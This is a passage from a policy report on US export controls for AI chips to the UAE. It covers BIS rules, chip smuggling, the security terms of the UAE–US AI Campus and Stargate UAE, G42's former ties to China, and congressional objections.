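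The government also has quicker tools than a new regulation. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS can also tell individual companies by letter that particular shipments need a license, as it did with Nvidia, and the November rule extends that practice to data centers with restricted customers. The June directive did much the same for models.

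Most of these powers are strongest before the chips leave. Once a developer has a cluster running in Riyadh, it doesn't need new permission to start another training run there unless a license condition requires it. BIS would keep some control because chips in large clusters fail constantly and each replacement shipment to a controlled country needs a license, but withholding replacements would take months to have an effect. To stop a run already under way, officials would probably have to restrict the model, as they did with Anthropic's.

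### Smuggling and the enforcement record

These rules depend on whether BIS can track chips after they leave the country. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips into China over the previous two calendar years, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. That is equivalent to roughly a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself. The top of the range is more than five times the bottom, and neither end is an established count, because any estimate of smuggling has to rest on indirect evidence.

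The estimate counts chips that entered China. It presumably leaves out chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought for use in Malaysia or that Chinese companies rented there. A national total also doesn't show which buildings the chips came from. A working training cluster is probably a poor place to steal chips from, because a missing chip would stall the run. Resale before installation seems more likely, through buyers with less to lose than a frontier developer.

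Four former Commerce officials, all anonymous, told CBS News that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. One said that enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia where Nvidia chips had been delivered, and that their superiors did nothing about it. Others said decisions were delayed because Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, wanted to approve even minor ones himself. By their account, up to 50 skilled staff left over 18 months, including specialists in chips and diversion.

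Public records support part of the account given by the former employees, who may hold grudges. BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List, its list of companies that need special permission to receive US technology, since October 9, 2025. The last gap of a full year was in 2008. The senior career posts for export administration and export enforcement were vacant. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also complained on television that Commerce had not followed through on chip enforcement that other departments supported.

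The Commerce Department did not respond to CBS News. When the department issued the May guidance, a BIS spokesperson told Reuters that the bureau "will continue to enforce export controls rigorously". The November rule is some evidence of that, though BIS says other parts of the government wrote it.

US policy toward China also loosened in some respects during this period. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review. The missing enforcement may therefore reflect both a choice about how strict to be and a shortage of staff.

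For a training site in the Gulf, the shortage of BIS staff is the bigger worry, because a developer's promises about guards, tenants or chip counts, made to get its license, are worth little unless someone from BIS eventually checks them on site.

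## What security terms govern the UAE campus?

The security terms for the UAE–US AI Campus come from a framework the two governments signed in May 2025, export licenses BIS granted later that year, and a BIS rule of July 2026. BIS published the rule in full, but outsiders know the framework and the licenses mainly from official summaries and press reports. Most of what they know about security inside the buildings comes from G42.

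### The May 2025 framework

The American and Emirati governments announced the framework during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. G42 and American technology companies are to build and run the 5-gigawatt campus, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Emirati companies and funds buy advanced American chips and, in return, help pay for data centers and power supply in the United States. BIS calls this a commitment to "matching investments". Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco, a partner in the project, described Gulf investors putting money into American construction "dollar for dollar", but neither he nor BIS gave an amount.

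Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers in the country. The quota does not appear in the embassy's account or the July 2026 rule, so it may have changed or lapsed. If the split still holds, American companies would control most of the chips in the UAE, though many could sit in buildings that G42 owns.

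Security is the vaguest part of the framework. The embassy describes a "new global benchmark for securing AI models, semiconductors and data" and says the two countries are aligning their regulations and security protocols. It gives no specific measure for protecting a model. A developer can't tell from this which country's standard applies when the two differ, or who checks that a site meets it.

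### Six months without agreed conditions

Soon after the visit, Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* pointed out that the administration had not disclosed crucial terms of its Gulf deals and perhaps had not settled them. The obvious model was Microsoft's $1.5 billion partnership with G42 in April 2024. The Biden administration had allowed Microsoft to sell advanced AI technology to the UAE on strict conditions, including that G42 cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* found it unclear whether the new administration would impose similar rules or whether the UAE would follow them.

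The embassy says the partnership is based on an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" with binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. Despite its name, Microsoft and G42 announced the agreement as part of their own deal, after consulting both governments. It is unclear whether the agreement binds OpenAI or Oracle.

Washington had reasons to settle the conditions before it shipped chips. A Reuters report carried by KSL, *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, cited a source who said organized smugglers had moved AI chips to China from countries including the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore. Washington also had leverage. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argued that only the United States could supply high-end chips at scale, so the administration could make continued access depend on concessions. That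 leverage shrinks with each shipment because a country that already has the chips has less to lose.

The first licenses came in October 2025, and only for American companies such as Oracle. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), citing Bloomberg, put the deals at billions of dollars and reported that the UAE had first agreed to reciprocal investments of an unspecified amount. G42 received no license, although its chairman and executives had traveled to Washington repeatedly that year to ask for chips. Security concerns may not explain all of the delay, since Rachel Ziemba, a risk analyst, suggested that the administration lacked the "bandwidth" to process licenses.

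On November 19, the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. For G42, that is about a third of the annual share that Reuters had reported. If each GB300 counts as one processor with a peak of about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 35,000 of them running at 40 percent of peak would still reach 10^26 operations, the diffusion rule's threshold for an advanced model, in about five weeks.

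The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* describes the conditions for this sale in two sentences. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements". The present tense suggests that the department announced the approvals while BIS was still working out the details. BIS usually keeps license conditions confidential, so the lack of detail isn't evidence that they are weak, but outsiders can't judge them.

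*US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes the sale as part of a broader policy of "Compute Diplomacy", in which Washington uses access to chips to strengthen alliances. The first advanced chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, according to Yousef Al Otaiba, its ambassador in Washington, quoted in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

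### The BIS rule of July 2026

For a short list of recipients, BIS replaced this case-by-case licensing with a rule that took effect on July 10, 2026. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, the BIS lists for chemical and biological weapons and for missile technology. It also added the UAE to Group A:5, which includes Washington's closest partners in export control.

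That move would normally have freed advanced chips from licensing, but BIS kept the license requirement for the UAE unless the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the chips) and every end user belong to an approved class.

| Approved recipients in the UAE | Advanced chips without a license? | Other sensitive goods under the STA exception? | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
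| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) is a standing permission to ship certain military and dual-use goods to trusted recipients. For a data center, it covers items such as thermal cameras. The government's approval does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, still needs licenses, but BIS intends to review its applications favorably. Anthropic is not on the list, so it would have to apply before it could receive chips without a license at its own site in the UAE.

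The rule keeps licensing in place and requires recipients to have BIS approval by name, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, which corrects some press reports that the rule made chips and military goods license-free for the UAE in general. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to confirm that approval for every end user and to continue their usual checks. The rule does not address whether a customer who rents chips over a network counts as an end user.

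For approved recipients, however, the July rule has no cap on the number of chips and none of the diffusion rule's security conditions for sites. BIS had imposed security requirements as conditions of its November 2025 approvals, but shipments to these recipients no longer need a license, so they have no license conditions. G42 may have accepted equivalent duties in a separate agreement.

BIS kept its older restrictions on Chinese-owned buyers. An exporter still needs a license if it knows that the chips will train a model for a Chinese party's use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Because these limits depend on who the customer is, they would not affect OpenAI if it trained its own model in Abu Dhabi.

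The November 2026 rule on remote access made it less clear whether the most powerful chips still need a license for the UAE. In July, BIS relied on the diffusion rule's worldwide license requirement for these chips, which was still in the regulations, instead of writing a new one for the UAE. BIS then deleted the worldwide requirement in November. Holland & Knight interprets the UAE requirement as still in force, which seems to be what BIS intended.

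### Must G42 become an American company?

In the explanation that precedes the legal text, BIS writes that G42 and Core42 must apply to keep their authorization if they "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027". The legal text does not include this condition. Under a note to the list of approved firms, the authorization expires on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS". On a literal reading, G42 could become a U.S. company in March and still lose its authorization in April if BIS issued no notice. Covington reads the two passages together and concludes that becoming a U.S. company would prevent the expiry.

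BIS does not define a US company. Export-control lawyers told the business news service EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language. G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake to an American buyer or put its most sensitive operations under a separate board. In the diffusion rule, BIS judged a company's nationality by where its ultimate parent was headquartered. Under that test, an American subsidiary of an Abu Dhabi holding company would not count as a US company.

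The Wall Street Journal reported in July that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to an American company, but did not name a buyer. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake already own stakes in G42. G42 told EnterpriseAM that it "continuously" assesses its options and would not comment on specific corporate matters.

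A sale would damage part of G42's business. G42 sells "sovereign AI", computing power that governments in the Middle East and Africa can keep under their legal control. American law enforcement with a warrant can demand data from an American company wherever the company stores it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, thinks American ownership would "fatally compromise" that pitch.

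June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that she expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status instead of restructuring G42 for it. The rule makes this fairly easy because G42 can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to notify the company. A request by March 1 should therefore produce an answer before the deadline. Because G42 has this alternative, the clause looks more like a checkpoint or a bargaining tool than a firm demand for a takeover, though the administration has taken stakes in other strategic companies, including Intel.

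The exemption covers new shipments and transfers, so G42 would not have to return chips if its approval expired. An expiry could still affect the American companies on the campus, even though their own approvals have no end date, because the exemption applies only if every end user is on the list. If G42 counts as a consignee or end user of the chips in Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle would need licenses for new deliveries and replacements there after April 6.

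### Who builds, owns and operates Stargate UAE

G42 (2025) says it is building the 1-gigawatt cluster "for OpenAI", with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank as partners. Its data center company, Khazna, is building the site with contractors including ALEC, which belongs to the Dubai government's investment company. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster once Khazna hands it over.

The campus therefore has an Emirati landlord and American tenants, as many commercial data centers do. The companies have not published the contracts that contain the important details. OpenAI's announcement leaves out who will own the chips, who will employ the technicians in the server halls and who can enter those halls. If Oracle owns the chips and its own staff maintain them, G42 may supply little more than a building with power and cooling. If G42 owns and services them, its employees would have regular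 physical access to machines that hold OpenAI's weights. The October 2025 licenses for American companies suggest the first arrangement, but G42 has since won the right to buy its own chips.

No capacity in the cluster has been publicly confirmed as operating. In February 2026, ALEC had put up the structures and was installing mechanical and electrical systems, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. In August, a Khazna executive told Khaleej Times (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026) that workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and were fitting them out, and that capacity would be handed over in 2026. At the end of October, The National wrote that the first 200 megawatts were still expected in 2026 but that their progress was unclear.

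OpenAI, Khazna and Ambassador Al Otaiba all put the campus's 2026 capacity at 200 megawatts, which matches the two buildings and Epoch AI's reading of satellite images. The embassy gives a higher figure of 500 megawatts. Everything beyond the first gigawatt is still only planned, and the UAE is revising that plan after the Iranian attacks.

### What G42 says it does to protect the chips

G42 described its protections to Semafor in 2025, while it was trying to win export licenses. It says it built its Emirati data centers only with hardware from Western countries, to rule out a Chinese back door. It keeps the computing equipment physically separate from cameras, cooling and other building systems, so that an attacker who breaks into the cooling system can't reach the servers from there. It screens customers, workers and visitors, and bars Chinese nationals from working in the data centers.

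G42 also encrypts data to FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for testing encryption modules. The standard is a reasonable minimum, but it covers only the component that encrypts data. Meeting it proves little about whether a technician with access to a running server could copy the contents of its memory.

Sensors record activity throughout the buildings, and G42 says it could notice a surge in computing that suggests a customer is training a large model. That would help catch a Chinese customer using a front company. The drawback for an American developer is that its landlord could use the same system to track the timing and scale of its training runs.

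At its existing sites, G42 runs advanced American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which it says it developed under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. The environment's controls follow the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls. The diffusion rule set a stricter standard, FedRAMP High, which draws on the same catalog but requires a specific set of controls and an outside assessor.

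In February 2026 G42 announced another layer of security, the assurance compute framework. It is meant to let the US government continuously see where the chips are, who controls them and who uses them, and to track their workloads cryptographically. The announcement mostly describes plans, and G42 says only that it "intends to deploy" the cryptographic tracking. The UAE Embassy writes as if the system already tracked every workload, but it calls the project a pilot in the same passage.

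The next day, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan before a House committee (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). He called it voluntary and said it could give American policymakers "total transparency" about clusters that G42 uses and owns. He spoke too early to report any results, and his remarks leave open whether the system would cover chips that Oracle or OpenAI owns in a G42 building.

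No outside assessor appears to have published an audit of any of these measures. The best evidence from outside G42 is indirect. The Biden administration granted G42 export licenses under its earlier protections, and Microsoft invested in it, so both presumably examined its plans in some detail. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities against diversion. One officer can help with smuggling investigations but cannot replace regular technical inspections of several large data centers.

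### Do any of the terms cover a training run?

| Document | What is public | Provisions on training, weights or stopping a run |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, May 2025 | Official summaries | A general aim of securing AI models |
| Licenses for American companies, October 2025 | Press reports | Unknown |
| Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Number of chips and a mention of security and reporting requirements | None in the public statement |
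| G42's assurance framework, February 2026 | The company's description | Tracking of how customers use chips |
| BIS rule, July 2026 | Full text | None, though older limits on training for Chinese parties still apply |

Under the publicly known terms, OpenAI could train its most capable model at Stargate UAE without asking the US government for permission, as long as the chips had arrived lawfully. The diffusion rule would have required BIS authorization for such a run.

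The public terms also give a developer little protection. They include no Emirati promise to keep the power on during a run, no ban on officials entering a server hall and no procedure for removing weights if relations break down. They give Washington no agreed way to halt a run either, although the Commerce Department could try to restrict the model, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. The confidential license conditions or the companies' contracts may cover some of this. Publishing at least the subjects of the license conditions would make them easier to rely on, and a government can publish a rule about who may enter a server hall without revealing its security measures.

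### What the United States gets in return

The administration's case for the July rule is as much about defense as about AI. The UAE has been a US Major Defense Partner since 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credits it with a key role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and considers it a regional leader in enforcing controls on sensitive goods. BIS adds in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the UAE has reaffirmed its commitment to match its AI investments at home with investments in American infrastructure.

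The Emirati government and some analysts add a commercial argument. Al Otaiba says the UAE has invested a trillion dollars in the United States, has committed another $1.4 trillion over ten years and is "not hedging" between American and Chinese technology. Soliman argues that Gulf data centers running American technology would help American companies compete with China's in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia.

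*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) concludes that the administration relaxed its controls significantly and that it is unclear what the United States got in return. The official documents largely support this on the economic side. The UAE made its $1.4 trillion pledge in early 2025, before the campus existed, and the matching investments date from the May 2025 framework. For July 2026, BIS reports only that the UAE reaffirmed them. BIS announced no new Emirati security duty and no amount that would let anyone check whether the investments match.

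The military side is harder to assess. If the rule rewards help in the war with Iran, the United States may already have benefited. That could justify better treatment for an ally, but it doesn't explain why BIS neither limited the number of chips nor published a security standard for the buildings that will house them.

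## Why do G42's past ties to China matter?

More people worry about the lack of a published security standard for the UAE campus because G42, the company building it, has a history with China. Until late 2023, G42 used Huawei equipment in its data centers, owned shares in Chinese technology companies and worked closely with Chinese partners. G42 says it has cut these ties. Its critics doubt that the break was complete, or expect it to last only as long as Abu Dhabi needs American chips.

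### What is documented and what is only alleged

Much of the public record comes from two accounts. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on interviews in late 2024 with Emirati officials and executives of G42 and Microsoft. The UAE embassy helped arrange some of the meetings. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, the other account, a Wall Street Journal investigation of July 2026, describes how the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to find out whether Washington could trust G42.

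| Tie | Date | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei equipment in G42's data centers | Until 2023 or 2024 | Documented; G42 says it removed the equipment |
| Covid-19 testing with the Chinese genomics company BGI | 2020 | Documented |
| Shares in ByteDance, xFusion and Honor | Until November 2023 | Documented; G42 says it gave them up |
| The messaging app ToTok | 2019 | US officials alleged Emirati spying; the developers denied it |
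| Chief executive Peng Xiao's work with Huawei at an earlier company | Between 2015 and 2019 | Reported by the Wall Street Journal |
| Flight software that went to Huawei and into Chinese missiles | By 2022 | Alleged; unclear whether G42 knew of the military use |
| Contacts with Chinese state companies after the break | After late 2023 | Alleged; the CIA officer thought junior staff might be responsible |

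G42 used Huawei equipment, but the amount is uncertain. A G42 representative told CSIS that the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, some of it Huawei's. The Wall Street Journal put the Huawei equipment at $150 million, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS's *미 CIA, 'AI 패권' 작전…UAE 기업의 '중국 유착 의혹' 비밀조사*. Both figures could be right if most of the hardware came from other Chinese makers, or if one is the purchase price and the other the value at removal. G42 later claimed that it built its data centers exclusively with Western hardware, which can only be true of the newer ones.

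G42's work with BGI has less to do with computing. In 2020 the two companies set up a Covid-19 testing laboratory in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department has since restricted exports to several BGI companies because it fears their genetic data could help Chinese surveillance. The partnership shows that G42 was willing to work with a sensitive Chinese partner, but it did not give anyone access to a data center.

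Xiao was born in China, went to university in Hawaii and gave up American citizenship for Emirati citizenship. None of that is evidence of disloyalty. Adevărul's *Spionul american care a deschis porțile Emiratelor Arabe către tehnologia SUA*, a Romanian summary of the Journal's story, describes the change of citizenship as a condition of joining the Emirati government's inner circle, which would tie him to Abu Dhabi rather than Beijing.

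Xiao's career is more relevant. From 2015 he ran the AI business of DarkMatter, an Abu Dhabi cybersecurity company. US prosecutors found that DarkMatter had used former National Security Agency hackers to monitor the UAE's political opponents, activists and journalists. According to SBS, Xiao's unit drew many of its employees from China, opened an affiliated office there and signed an agreement with Huawei to develop AI for city surveillance. DarkMatter largely broke up after an FBI investigation in 2019, and Xiao's unit became the basis of G42.

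The New York Times reported in December 2019 that, according to American officials, the Emirati government used the app ToTok to track its users' conversations and movements. Corporate records linked the app to G42. ToTok and DarkMatter's hacking are stronger evidence about Emirati surveillance than about China, so they should probably concern a developer worried about its Emirati host more than one worried about the Chinese government.

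The most serious allegation, which became public in October 2025, is that G42 gave Huawei flight software that the Chinese military then used to improve its air-to-air missiles. In 2022, American intelligence agencies collected information suggesting this, according to a Financial Times report cited in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) by FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank. Middle East Eye reports that American officials believed the software would give Chinese fighter jets more time to target American ones in a war over Taiwan. It adds that the UAE may not have broken any law.

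Outsiders can't check this claim, because the evidence is an anonymous account of secret intelligence. If it is accurate, it matters more than any of the shareholdings, because G42 itself would have handed over the technology, without any Chinese supplier having to steal it.

Adevărul writes that the United States also learned from intercepted communications that China hoped to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and AI algorithms. This doesn't show that G42 agreed to help or that China succeeded.

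### How G42 broke with its Chinese partners

Gannon, working under cover as an American diplomat, collected intelligence on G42 and also told Emirati officials what the company would have to change before the US government would let it have advanced chips. In November 2023, G42 gave up its holdings in ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and in xFusion and Honor, two former Huawei businesses that make servers and phones. A senior G42 representative told CSIS that the company did this "willingly". In December 2023, Xiao told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides."

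Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42 had transferred its Chinese holdings to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE national security adviser who chairs G42, also oversees Lunate. CSIS concludes that the transfer looks more like a reorganization than a true divestment. It also points out that Lunate offers an exchange-traded fund with large holdings in Alibaba, Meituan and Xiaomi. This is weaker evidence, because a fund for Chinese and Hong Kong shares would hold such companies regardless of Abu Dhabi's view of them.

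The evidence that G42 removed the hardware is better. Microsoft officials told CSIS that their staff had visited G42's sites and watched workers strip out Huawei equipment. Microsoft had a reason to say this, because it needed export licenses for its own project with G42, but a false account would have been risky because American officials could inspect the sites. G42 also agreed to appoint an outside auditor to check its compliance.

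CSIS finds it odd that Beijing did not complain in public, since it has retaliated when other countries removed Chinese equipment. The silence could mean that the two governments had a quiet understanding, or that China did not want to risk the rest of a valuable trading relationship. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times did object in *无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* (2026), but it blamed Washington, not Abu Dhabi. It argued that American spies had looked hard and confirmed only ordinary business ties, and that "national security" was a pretext for unfair competition.

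Some American officials were still suspicious and asked Gannon to look into signs that G42 remained in contact with Chinese state companies. He reported that lower-level employees might have acted on their own and that the contacts did not prove Xiao had broken his word. Maher Bitar, a national-security official in the Biden administration, feared that Gannon was overlooking clear evidence of duplicity and had become too close to his hosts, according to Adevărul.

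NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path* reports that when American intelligence found a possible problem, Gannon gave Emirati officials quiet hints so that they could deal with it. This was a quick way to end unwanted ties, but a company that receives such hints also learns which of its contacts the CIA can see, and could hide them better. A clean record after 2023 is therefore weaker evidence that G42 cut its ties to China than it would be if G42 had not known what the Americans were finding.

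### What Microsoft's investment added

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 alongside the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The deal reportedly bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance and requires G42 to get Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries.

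The US government added its own conditions when it licensed chips for a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE later that year. These barred China, its officials and anyone under sanctions from accessing the facility, according to GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE*.

The deal relies on more than a promise from G42, because an American company runs the machines and could lose its license if a Chinese customer gains access to them. A board seat also gives Microsoft some view of G42's wider business. But a director sees what management shows the board, which might never hear about junior employees' contacts with Chinese companies.

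It is less clear how much can be learned from the arrangement about a frontier training run. G42 and Khazna were building three sites that Microsoft intended to use for inference, with room for roughly 80,000 to 90,000 Nvidia H100s. Even a good record there would not show how G42 would behave if its buildings held a developer's unreleased model. G42's executives also complained to CSIS that compliance made their costs too high and drove customers to less strict competitors, so the company has a commercial reason to want lighter terms.

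### The warnings from Commerce staff

Politico reported in July 2026 that the White House gave the UAE wider access to American technology despite warnings from Commerce Department staff of serious security risks. According to a letter from Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, staff warned that the technology could end up in China, and the administration overruled career officials when it moved the UAE into Country Group A:5 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Her letter also describes the UAE as a long-standing transshipment point for controlled goods bound for China and the Middle East.

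The staff gave these warnings more than two years after G42's break with China, so they bear more directly on present risk than the old shareholdings do. They are assessments of risk, not findings that G42 had diverted anything. Warren asked the department for copies of any analysis behind the decision, which suggests she was relying on Politico's reporting and had not seen the staff's evidence.

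In 2025 some American officials wanted to deny G42 any chips of its own, Middle East Eye reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. The Commerce Department still approved a sale to G42 that November.

The administration's public replies are mostly general. In July the department cited the UAE's "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of sensitive U.S. technology", according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called the rule change one of the administration's most significant achievements. Ambassador Al Otaiba said it built on decades of dependable cooperation.

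Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state, has come closest to answering the objection about G42's ties to China. He told Congress that the ties had been severed "to the best of his knowledge" and that the UAE had taken "verifiable steps" after a thorough review, according to a news report reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. He did not say what the steps were. Combs reported that in February 2026 Helberg also told a House committee that the UAE had worked to address American concerns about particular transactions with China.

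Critics have another reason to discount these assurances. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The White House denies any conflict of interest. The investment makes the administration a less convincing judge of G42's safety, though it doesn't show that G42 is unsafe.

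### Which risks could the break remove?

Whether G42's past ties to China matter for a future training run depends on how China would get access to the chips or the model. That access could come through suppliers, individuals or the Emirati state.

A Chinese supplier could leave a hidden way into the equipment, or its technicians could gain access while repairing it. Removing the equipment largely solves this, and an inspector can confirm the removal by opening the racks. But it does not address the networks outside the building. CSIS notes that e&, the state-owned telecommunications company, signed a new memorandum with Huawei in February 2024, three months after G42's break. It covered energy use in e&'s infrastructure, including data centers. As of 2021, e& also owned 40 percent of Khazna, though that stake may have changed since. Strong encryption should protect weights that cross a network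 containing Huawei equipment, so the remaining danger is probably more disruption than theft.

Staff are harder to check than hardware. G42's ban on Chinese nationals addresses the most obvious risk, but Chinese intelligence could still recruit an employee of another nationality. Former colleagues can also stay in touch after two companies cut ties. If junior employees did keep up contacts with Chinese state companies, G42's break with China failed to end these personal ties. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping G42's staff away from its servers.

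G42's investments were probably the least important of its ties to China. Its fund owned about $100 million of ByteDance, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). This small stake gives ByteDance no access to G42's machines. At most, Abu Dhabi could lose money on it by angering Beijing. Moving the shares to Lunate is therefore more worrying as a sign of bad faith than as a security risk. If Abu Dhabi kept the shares under another name, it might be willing to keep other relationships the same way.

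G42 cannot fix the problem of the Emirati state's own ties to China. One senior official told CSIS that "decoupling is the right word" for sensitive technology, but another called a complete break with China "anathema". China is the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023. The two countries' air forces held a joint exercise in Xinjiang in July 2024, months after G42 said it could not work with both the United States and China.

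The UAE's hedging between the United States and China doesn't mean that it would pass American models to China. It profits from both countries, so it has good reason not to be caught betraying either, and it would risk its supply of American chips. Biden administration officials such as Brett McGurk argued that shutting the UAE out would push it toward China permanently. The war with Iran supports their view of the UAE as a partner, since the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes alongside the United States and took heavy retaliation. But Iran had attacked the UAE, which gave it a reason to fight that it would not have in a dispute with China. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that being a good partner on Iran doesn't show that a country can keep a data center secure.

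Emirati officials repeatedly told CSIS that they had chosen the United States because they thought it led in AI technology. CSIS infers that the UAE could turn back to Chinese companies if that lead disappeared, as it did with 5G networks. Tahnoon and his brother, the president, would make that choice, regardless of G42's contracts. An American buyer for G42 would put more distance between the company and the state, but the data center would still be on Emirati land.

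G42's past is therefore fairly good evidence that Abu Dhabi will deal with both the United States and China when it can, but much weaker evidence that a Chinese company has access to the campus now. None of the known episodes involves stolen model weights or smuggled Nvidia chips. The missile software, if the intelligence is right, comes closest to what critics fear, because it would mean that G42 had passed on sensitive technology, perhaps without knowing its final use. Keeping the developer's technology from G42 would prevent a repeat, which replacing Huawei's hardware would not do.

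### Sites where G42 has no part

The objection to G42 does not apply to clusters in Norway, Japan or Saudi Arabia. In Saudi Arabia, critics would need evidence about Humain or whichever company owned the site. A site can also be unsafe without G42's involvement. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, according to a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

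Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, has come under suspicion of chip diversion even though Singapore has much closer security ties with Washington than the UAE had in 2023. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over a criminal investigation. According to CBS News, The Information reported that at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips had reached Chinese companies since 2023 through firms linked to one Megaspeed executive. That figure comes from unnamed people close to the executive, and investigators have not established it.

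Helberg told the House committee that worries about China apply to the "vast majority of US partners", including Canada. That is fair for suppliers and customers, since Chinese companies sell equipment and rent computing power in many countries. It is less fair for the state's role, because the UAE's national security adviser, unlike Canada's, chairs G42, which owns the data center, and oversees the fund that took over G42's Chinese shares.

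## What have members of Congress objected to?

Members of Congress were worried about G42's history more than a year before the UAE campus was announced. Since then, members have objected to AI deals in the Gulf on three grounds: that American chips or know-how will reach China, that the United States is moving a critical industry offshore, and that Emirati money bought the policy. Critics often raise all three in one letter, although fixing one problem may do nothing to address the others.

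### Chips and know-how reaching China

In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who then chaired the House Select Committee on China (2024), asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to consider adding G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List. He feared that hardware and software that companies such as Microsoft and Dell sold to G42 would end up with its affiliates in China. He also worried about joint research with American universities, which could transfer know-how even if no chips were shipped.

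Some of Gallagher's claims rest on documents he did not identify. The committee's summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), goes further than he did by accusing a scientist of stealing military-funded research from UCLA. Gallagher wrote that the man did such research while enrolled in a Chinese government talent program. The Commerce Department later approved chips for G42.

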